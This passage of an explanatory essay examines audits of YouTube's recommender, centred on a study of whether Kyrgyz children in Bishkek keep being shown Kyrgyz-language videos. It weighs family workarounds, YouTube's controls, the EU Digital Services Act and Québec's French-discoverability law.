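This finding and that of Haroon and colleagues can both be true, although they sound contradictory, because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose that 40% of the next videos a person chose would be far right, that a bot following recommendations from the same history gets 25%, and that a newcomer gets 3%. YouTube has then diluted the interest relative to the person's own choices, but reinforced it relative to what a newcomer sees. A paradox would require the bot's share to be lower than the newcomer's, which the counterfactual bots were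 not designed to test.

In a second experiment, bots with a history of far-right viewing switched to moderate news, and the researchers counted how many videos it took for their recommendations to match those of a moderate viewer with no far-right history. Sidebar recommendations took about 30 videos to match, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. Homepage recommendations took longer, especially for bots with more history.

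If YouTube stops taking old videos into account, a viewer's recommendations can drift, but the drift should stop once they match what someone without those videos would get. If YouTube had merely forgotten the ten Kyrgyz cartoons, the child's share of Kyrgyz recommendations should have fallen to that of a newcomer on the same walk and no further. It could fall lower only if the cartoons still had some effect. YouTube might, for instance, stop taking the language into account while still treating the viewer as a small child.

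### How the design of an audit changes its result

Audits of YouTube have often reached opposite conclusions. Chandio and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the auditors' choices. Their puppets first watched either 32 little-known fringe videos, such as arguments for a flat earth, or 32 popular videos on the same subjects. Each puppet then opened one more video, either obscure or popular, and followed the recommendations from there.

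That last video could affect the popularity of the recommendations more than the 32 training videos before it. Among puppets trained on fringe videos, the recommendations averaged 4.93 million views if the puppet had started from the popular video and 1.72 million if it had started from the obscure one. Replacing all 32 training videos made a smaller difference. Among puppets that started from the obscure video, the recommendations averaged 4.32 million views after popular training and 1.80 million after fringe training.

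An audit's result may therefore depend on where it stops. In these experiments, the recommendations ten steps down had less than half as many views as those at the first step and came from a narrower range of channels. But in the Shorts audit, views rose after the first step. A rule such as "YouTube drifts towards popular videos" might hold only for some parts of the platform, or only at some steps.

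Where a puppet clicks also matters. In the counterfactual-bot experiment, the estimated gap between real people and bots was about three times as large when the bots picked from the homepage (0.047 on the partisanship scale) as when they picked at random from the sidebar (0.016). The Kyrgyz puppets moved between recommendations and the homepage, so a different balance might have changed how fast their Kyrgyz share fell.

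Auditors have no standard number of videos for establishing an interest. The Shorts bots started from one, the conspiracy bots watched 15, Haroon's puppets watched 100, and ISD played more than 150 several times over. The signal from a single video disappeared fastest, but watching more videos did not always make the effect last longer. Fifteen conspiracy videos appear to have had a lasting effect, while the effect of 120 far-right videos faded from the sidebar after 30 moderate ones.

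Two of Chandio's results bear directly on the methods used in Bishkek. First, puppets that relied on cookies got recommendations that did not differ significantly from those of puppets signed in to accounts. This supports the decision by Escher and colleagues to do without accounts, though Chandio and colleagues compared only four sets of recommendations of each kind, and they looked at popularity, channels and subjects without measuring language. (Clearing an account's history did change its recommendations.)

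Second, whether a puppet watched 10% of a video or all of it made no detectable difference. Chandio and colleagues suspect that YouTube counts anything over about 30 seconds as a full view. If they are right, a randomly clicked video that a puppet in Bishkek watched for half a minute could have counted as much as a cartoon it had watched for five minutes.

### Few audits cover small languages

The politics audits in English may be a poor guide to Kyrgyz cartoons for another reason. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) point out in *WEIRD Audits?* that the same algorithm can behave differently in another language or country because it has different content to choose from. They reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. English was a focus of 132, followed by German with 15, Russian with nine and French with seven. Arabic was a focus of three.

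Eight languages, including Estonian and Amharic, had one audit each. Kyrgyz, Catalan, Basque, Welsh and Irish are missing from the list, although 17 or 18 audits covered a mixture of languages that the review does not break down. The counts include seven audits in French and four that covered Canada, but they don't show whether any of these examined French in Québec. Estonian has far fewer speakers than Kyrgyz, so the number of speakers can't be the only reason researchers overlook a language. Where researchers work probably matters too, since more than half of the audits had an author at an American institution.

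The review by Urman and colleagues could have missed some work. They searched one database in English and also tried six other major languages, which turned up no further empirical audits, but these searches could have missed an audit published in Catalan or Welsh. Escher and colleagues state that no earlier audit had assessed how algorithms spread Indigenous content.

Even in large languages, many audits could not have detected the paradox. Urman counted 87 audits that collected results without simulating a particular kind of user, and 48 that simulated users with specific characteristics or behaviour. A study can detect the paradox only if it does both, with the two groups visiting the same pages at the same time.

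Catalan speakers have documented a related problem in web search. According to Aliança per la Presència Digital del Català (2023), an alliance that promotes Catalan online, users began to notice in mid-2022 that Spanish-language pages dominated their results, even when they had set their devices to Catalan and the same content existed in Catalan. The search companies declined to explain and asked for evidence beyond users' impressions, so the alliance compiled its report. Because these users had stated their language in their settings, the search engines did not have to infer it from behaviour. The complaint is more like the Kyrgyz searches for Minecraft than the child with ten cartoons.

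A conference talk on Catalan in social media by Tudela-Isanta and Milà-Garcia (2026), in *La presència del català a les plataformes digitals i les xarxes socials*, describes the language as present and active there and discusses how its speakers make it visible. It cites earlier work on Twitter, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Twitch. Neither the talk nor the alliance's report compares the video recommendations of Catalan viewers with those of new users.

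Catalan would be a good language for repeating the Kyrgyz experiment, since it has a very popular children's channel and a much larger language competing for the same viewers. One group of puppets in Barcelona could watch ten Catalan children's songs and a second group only a wordless clip, before both groups browsed. If the first group were then shown less Catalan than the second, it would be much harder to attribute the Kyrgyz result to one playlist. The researchers would first have to check that the second group was shown a reasonable amount of Catalan, because otherwise the first group could hardly be shown less.

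Records from real viewers could show people choosing for themselves, which puppets can't do. The think tank interface used such records in a policy brief on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the risks of online platforms. YouTube users had donated the data in the summer of 2021, before the law existed. It covered a news playlist, search results and "up next" suggestions. Donated records would show whether children who choose Kyrgyz videos keep getting them. But nearly all donors already have a viewing history, so researchers would still have to find new users elsewhere.

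## What can viewers, platforms and lawmakers do?

Before the YouTube audit, parents in Bishkek tried to limit their children's viewing by hiding phones and remote controls on top of refrigerators and wardrobes, or by allowing only 30 minutes of screen time after homework. Few could keep this up. In many households one or both parents were working abroad, and young mothers often had in-laws and guests to look after. Escher and colleagues therefore tested two things a family could do without taking the phone away: sharing a device with an adult and typing searches in the full Kyrgyz alphabet.

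### Sharing a phone with an adult

In the sharing experiment, a puppet watched ten videos for adults, paused for five minutes as if a parent were handing over the phone, and then watched ten videos for children. It then browsed at random for eight steps. The team paired adults watching in Kyrgyz or Russian with children watching in either language, and compared these pairs with children who had a device to themselves. Where the team reports the number of runs, each arrangement had between 29 and 38.

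When the adult and the child both watched in Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz videos remained more common than Russian or English ones at all eight steps. Their share probably fell somewhat between the first step and the last, although the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). A family would mostly notice how much Kyrgyz was on the screen, and that remained high. For a child alone, the odds of a Kyrgyz video fell by two-thirds.

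Sharing with an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos also raised the number of Kyrgyz recommendations for children who had watched Russian cartoons, again at every step. This may be more useful in Bishkek, where the children mostly watched in Russian.

It is less certain that children would watch what appeared. Many of the 20 videos that YouTube recommended most often on the shared Kyrgyz devices were films. Escher and colleagues argue that these would suit children too, because "film" was a popular search in both the children's and the general lists on Google Trends. This is weak evidence, because a child who searches for a film may not want a drama made for adults. A puppet that clicks at random will open a drama that a four-year-old might skip in favour of the one Russian cartoon on the page.

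The experiment also gave the adult and the child ten videos each. Caregivers said their children spent at least two or three hours a day with online media, and the researchers suspected the true figure was much higher. If a parent watches half an hour of Kyrgyz films a day and the child watches two and a half hours of Russian cartoons, only a sixth of the phone's viewing time is in Kyrgyz. Nobody has tested whether the effect holds at that ratio.

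Sharing also reduces privacy. If a parent looks up an illness or a political speech, the children may see related videos the next morning, and an older child can't keep an interest private from the family. The parent's phone may also be in another country, since up to a fifth of the Kyrgyz population was working abroad in 2022.

A family may be able to avoid these drawbacks, because the experiment did not involve a second person. YouTube received one browser's history of twenty videos, and it would receive the same history if a parent played ten Kyrgyz films on the child's own tablet. If the films produced the effect, the parent could do this every week or so and keep a separate phone. The researchers advise families not to buy separate devices, but their result supports this easier method just as well.

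### Searching in Kyrgyz

Kyrgyz has three letters that Russian lacks: ң, ө and ү. Keyboards in Kyrgyzstan use the Russian layout, so typing these letters takes a long press on a phone or a shortcut on a computer. Many people type н, о and у instead. Escher and colleagues took 25 Kyrgyz search terms containing at least one of the three letters and ran each search with both spellings.

On average, the Russian substitutes returned one fewer Kyrgyz video in the top ten (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.82) and 1.12 more Russian ones (0.06 to 2.18). For "three cats", there were three fewer Kyrgyz videos and five more Russian ones.

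The paper gives effect sizes of 2.18 and −2.5 on Cohen's d, but these match the t statistics from the significance tests and were probably printed in the wrong column. Cohen's d divides the average difference by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Dividing the printed values by 5, the square root of the number of terms, gives 0.44 and −0.50, which are moderate effects. The 25 terms also overlap. "Cartoons for boys" and "cartoons for kids" have the same Kyrgyz translation, and three of the terms are versions of "dance if you know this trend". In four cases the retyped version also dropped another letter, so the missing Kyrgyz letters may not explain the whole difference.

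Still, a long press takes little effort, and one more Kyrgyz video in ten is worth having. Translating the search should help more. The team advises caregivers to translate a child's Russian request into Kyrgyz before typing it, because YouTube's search responds to words that exist only in Kyrgyz. This won't work for Minecraft or Harry Potter, which are spelled the same in both languages. A parent could add the word *кыргызча* ("in Kyrgyz"), as some people in Kyrgyzstan already do when looking for films and karaoke, but the audit did not test this with the children's search terms.

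All of this needs an adult, or a child who can spell, to do the searching. Playlists of Kyrgyz videos may work better for toddlers, who choose by pointing. The researchers suggest that families make and share these playlists because they bypass the recommender. But someone has to make the playlist, and the child has to be willing to keep watching it.

### Buttons and written requests

The family that blocked popular Russian bloggers then found the children watching almost everything in English. They had run into a general weakness of YouTube's controls, which is that a block excludes videos without indicating what the family wants instead.

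Around 2022, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's feedback buttons using recommendation data shared by tens of thousands of volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" had more effect than "dislike", but neither reliably stopped unwanted recommendations. Some people Mozilla surveyed had resorted to logging out, opening new accounts or using privacy tools to control what they saw.

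Mozilla proposed letting people exclude topics or keywords and specify what they were interested in, including the format and variety of videos. It also wanted YouTube to give this feedback more weight than watch time. Mozilla's findings are old, and the system has changed a good deal since. YouTube has moved some way towards letting people state their interests.

On 27 May 2026, Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* reported that YouTube was introducing a feed that users in the United States could create by writing a request. YouTube suggests, for example, asking for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. Each account can have one custom feed at a time, and the request expires after 30 days without use. According to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, users must be signed in with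 their watch history turned on. A similar feature, "Ask for videos any way you like", has the same requirements and works only on computers.

A written request such as "cartoons in Kyrgyz for a four-year-old" could solve one of the problems in the Kyrgyz case, because it specifies the language, which a recommender would otherwise have to infer from ten cartoons. But both features work only in English and only in the United States, and a child watching without an account couldn't use them even there. No one has published a test of either feature with a small language.

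The custom feed may also do little for the ordinary homepage. YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed join the normal watch history and may influence the main recommendations. A child who used it would have more Kyrgyz cartoons in their history, but the puppet accounts in Bishkek already had those. If the main system doesn't keep recommending Kyrgyz videos after ten cartoons, the benefit might end whenever the child leaves the custom feed.

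Kyrgyz-speaking families in the United States could already test whether a request for Kyrgyz cartoons in a YouTube custom feed also changes the homepage. They could set up pairs of new accounts, watch the same ten cartoons on each, and create a custom feed with a written request for Kyrgyz cartoons on only one account in each pair. After a week of similar viewing, they would count the Kyrgyz videos in the custom feed and on both homepages. A custom feed full of Kyrgyz videos would show that YouTube can find them on request. If both homepages had a similar number of Kyrgyz videos, the request had not carried over to the homepage.

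### Filters, labels and dubbing

Escher and colleagues want YouTube to let viewers set a language for their recommendations. This would address the effect more directly than any existing control, because the system would no longer have to infer the language from what people watch.

The filter would have to be applied to the catalogue before the system searches for candidates. If candidate generation fetched 300 videos and only four were in Kyrgyz, filtering them afterwards would leave four videos for six places. Filtering the catalogue first would leave thousands to choose from. Google's engineers have already limited one of YouTube's retrieval models to videos from the previous week, so limiting a model to one language looks feasible.

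It would also need to identify which videos are in Kyrgyz, and software may not be able to do this from the sound. YouTube could start with labels supplied by creators. Labelling two channels, Balastan and UNICEF Kyrgyzstan, would cover more than 1,300 hours of video. Wordless cartoons would need a separate rule, because a filter that removed only Russian and English would let them all through.

The researchers' other proposals are weaker. They suggest that YouTube could limit repeated recommendations of Russian videos to Kyrgyz children, as it already limits some videos about body ideals for teenagers. But English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz ones in the browsing experiment, so limiting Russian might only make room for more of those. They also suggest that YouTube use location to favour Kyrgyz when a search term is spelled the same in Kyrgyz and Russian. This would give the wrong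 results to Bishkek's many native Russian speakers. The viewer's language setting would be a fairer guide, if YouTube gave it more weight than it seemed to in the audit.

A platform could also act without asking the viewer anything. For example, it could keep each language's share of the recommendation list close to its share of the viewing history, or guarantee that little-watched videos are sometimes shown. The advantage of a filter is that it affects only families who turn it on.

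Automatic dubbing, in which software translates the speech in a video and adds a synthetic voice, would let a child watch the Russian hit in Kyrgyz. The recommender would no longer have to choose between the popular video and the child's language. This depends on good software for spoken Kyrgyz. If the tools work only for widely spoken languages, they could make things worse by giving English cartoons Russian versions that compete with Kyrgyz cartoons.

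Dubbing also wouldn't give parents everything they want. The heroine of *Masha and the Bear* would still wear Russian folk costume, and ethnically Kyrgyz people hardly ever appeared in the audit's Russian-language videos. Parents who fear that their children are losing Kyrgyz traditions along with the language would still need videos made in Kyrgyzstan.

### Europe's option without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives viewers some legal rights over recommenders. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on what the law means for online advertising, describes this as roughly a version of the recommender without personalisation. Article 27 covers viewers' ability to choose between the options and change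 their choice.

In the Kyrgyz case, turning off personalisation might in theory help a viewer who wants more videos in that language, because newcomers saw more Kyrgyz than the child did by the end of the browsing session. But the default list would serve the child's other interests less well, since it would presumably include plenty of songs and films for adults.

Turning off profiling would do harm where newcomers see little of a language. Suppose Catalan makes up 5% of the default list in Barcelona and 40% of the recommendations to someone who watches mostly in Catalan. Without profiling, that person's share of Catalan recommendations would fall to 5%. The adults in Bishkek who got mainly Kyrgyz recommendations after watching Kyrgyz videos would lose out too. The option helps only viewers whom personalisation has left worse off than newcomers, and few viewers can tell whether that has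 happened to them.

Viewers may not even have a default list to return to, because YouTube now leaves the homepage empty for some people without a watch history. The law also protects only users in the EU, so it doesn't help a family in Bishkek.

The checks on these rules are also fairly light. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audits that platforms must commission under the Act. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY reported comparing recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the choices had an effect. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported checking that users could find and change the setting, and the two reports were nearly identical. A Catalan or Irish speaker can learn very little from either kind of check about whether the setting brings more videos in their language.

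Another part of the Act gives approved researchers access to platform data for studying risks to society, and it could be more useful for finding the cause. Mozilla argued that platforms should go further and provide tools that simulate a user's path through the recommendations. With such a tool, an outside team could, in an afternoon, simulate the same eight steps for newcomers and for children who watch Kyrgyz videos.

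### Québec's law on finding French

In December 2025, the provincial assembly of Québec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, unanimously adopted *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025), as BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports. The law gives everyone a right to "discoverability" of original French-language cultural content. It defines this as the content being available and easy to find, "in particular by a person not searching for it", which would include a child browsing cartoons.

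The Act leaves most details to later regulations. The government may set the quantity or proportion of French content that platforms must offer, and may impose separate duties on how they recommend, promote or display it. It may also set standards for metadata, the information attached to each video, which could include the language labels that a filter needs. A company that disobeys an order from the minister faces a fine of $30,000 to $300,000. Each day counts as a separate offence, so fines for a year of disobedience could in theory exceed $100 million.

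It isn't clear that YouTube will have to comply. The original bill excluded social media, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Quebec proposes French language legislation targeting digital platforms* (2025). The adopted text has no such exclusion and covers any platform for viewing audiovisual content online, but it lets the government make exceptions.

The law had also not taken effect by late August 2026, and the province still had to create an oversight office and write the regulations (Geist, 2026, *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S...*). During the provincial election campaign in September, the Parti québécois set out its own plans for culture. Plante (2026), in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*, reported that the party would aim to require 30% French-language content on the large platforms.

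A quota on the catalogue would do little about the Kyrgyz effect, since YouTube already had plenty of Kyrgyz cartoons that it wasn't recommending. It also makes little sense for a site where the public uploads the videos, because YouTube would have to pay for videos or delete other people's to meet it. A subscription service with 900 English titles and 100 French ones could reach 30% French by adding 286 French titles or dropping 667 English ones. Geist, a Canadian law professor who opposes the Act, expects services to cut English programming, which would leave viewers with less to choose from.

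A duty on recommendations would address the problem more directly, but much depends on how the regulator measures compliance. If Kyrgyzstan had required 20% of recommendations to be in Kyrgyz, an inspector who opened YouTube in a clean browser in Bishkek would have found at least 25% and concluded that it complied. But for a child who had watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons, the share would have fallen to about 15% after eight steps. An average over all viewers could hide the same gap.

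The rule could instead require that people who watch in a language get at least as much of it as newcomers on the same pages. A platform might comply by showing newcomers less Kyrgyz, so the regulator would need a minimum for newcomers too. Québec Official Publisher's text lets the minister demand data, excluding personal information, on how easily people find French content and how much they watch. Figures grouped by what viewers had watched before would show whether regular viewers get less than newcomers. The public has no right to see the documents platforms hand over, so outside researchers might never be able to check.

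The Act also lets a platform negotiate "substitute measures" that achieve the Act's aims at least as well, for up to four years at a time. Any money the government receives under these agreements goes to a fund for producing French-language content online and making it easier to find. More production would help where a language has too few videos, but in Bishkek the recommender would rank new cartoons the same way as the old ones.

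### Choice, cost and who decides

Mathieu Lacombe, the minister behind the Québec law, says the aim is to leave people free to watch what they want once French content is easy to find. Slator's *Quebec to Introduce French-Language Requirements for Streaming Platforms* quotes him as saying "we want them to have the choice". This partly answers the objection about viewer choice, because nobody has to click on a recommendation. But a screen has room for only a few recommendations, so reserving a place for one video displaces another. In the earlier watch-time example, replacing the Russian hit with the Kyrgyz cartoon reduced expected viewing by 0.8 minutes. The loss would be greater for a child who has no interest in Kyrgyz.

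A quota could backfire. If YouTube shows Kyrgyz cartoons to many children who ignore them, its models may learn to predict little interest in the cartoons and rank them lower wherever the quota doesn't apply. Showing the cartoons first to children who have already watched something in Kyrgyz would reduce this risk, and those are the children who were losing out in the audit.

Language filters don't settle the question of choice either, because in a family the person who sets the filter is often not the person who watches. Parents in Bishkek wanted videos in Kyrgyz, and many of their children wanted them in Russian. A strict filter might send the children to another app. A filter that reserved half of the recommendations for Kyrgyz would leave the children something they liked, and might be easier for families to accept.

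Québec's law also faces opponents more powerful than its viewers. Blakes' *Bill 109 passes Quebec to regulate French language content discoverability*, another law firm's summary, notes that Canadian courts treat broadcasting as a federal matter and that the federal regulator is already working on rules for finding Canadian content. Geist predicts that if the law takes effect, it will face a constitutional challenge, which the federal government will almost certainly support. The United States has raised the law in trade talks with Canada, and the talks broke down in August 2026. Canada's ambassador confirmed that French-language content on American streaming services was part of the dispute, although the American government denied that French was a concern.

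Kyrgyzstan would have much less influence in an argument like this, because it has about seven million people and YouTube doesn't offer its children's app there. Escher and colleagues expect that change will take organised pressure from users, and suggest campaigning for a language filter. That would be a modest request, and campaigners could make it jointly with speakers of other small languages, since the same filter would work for Welsh or Catalan once the videos were labelled by language.
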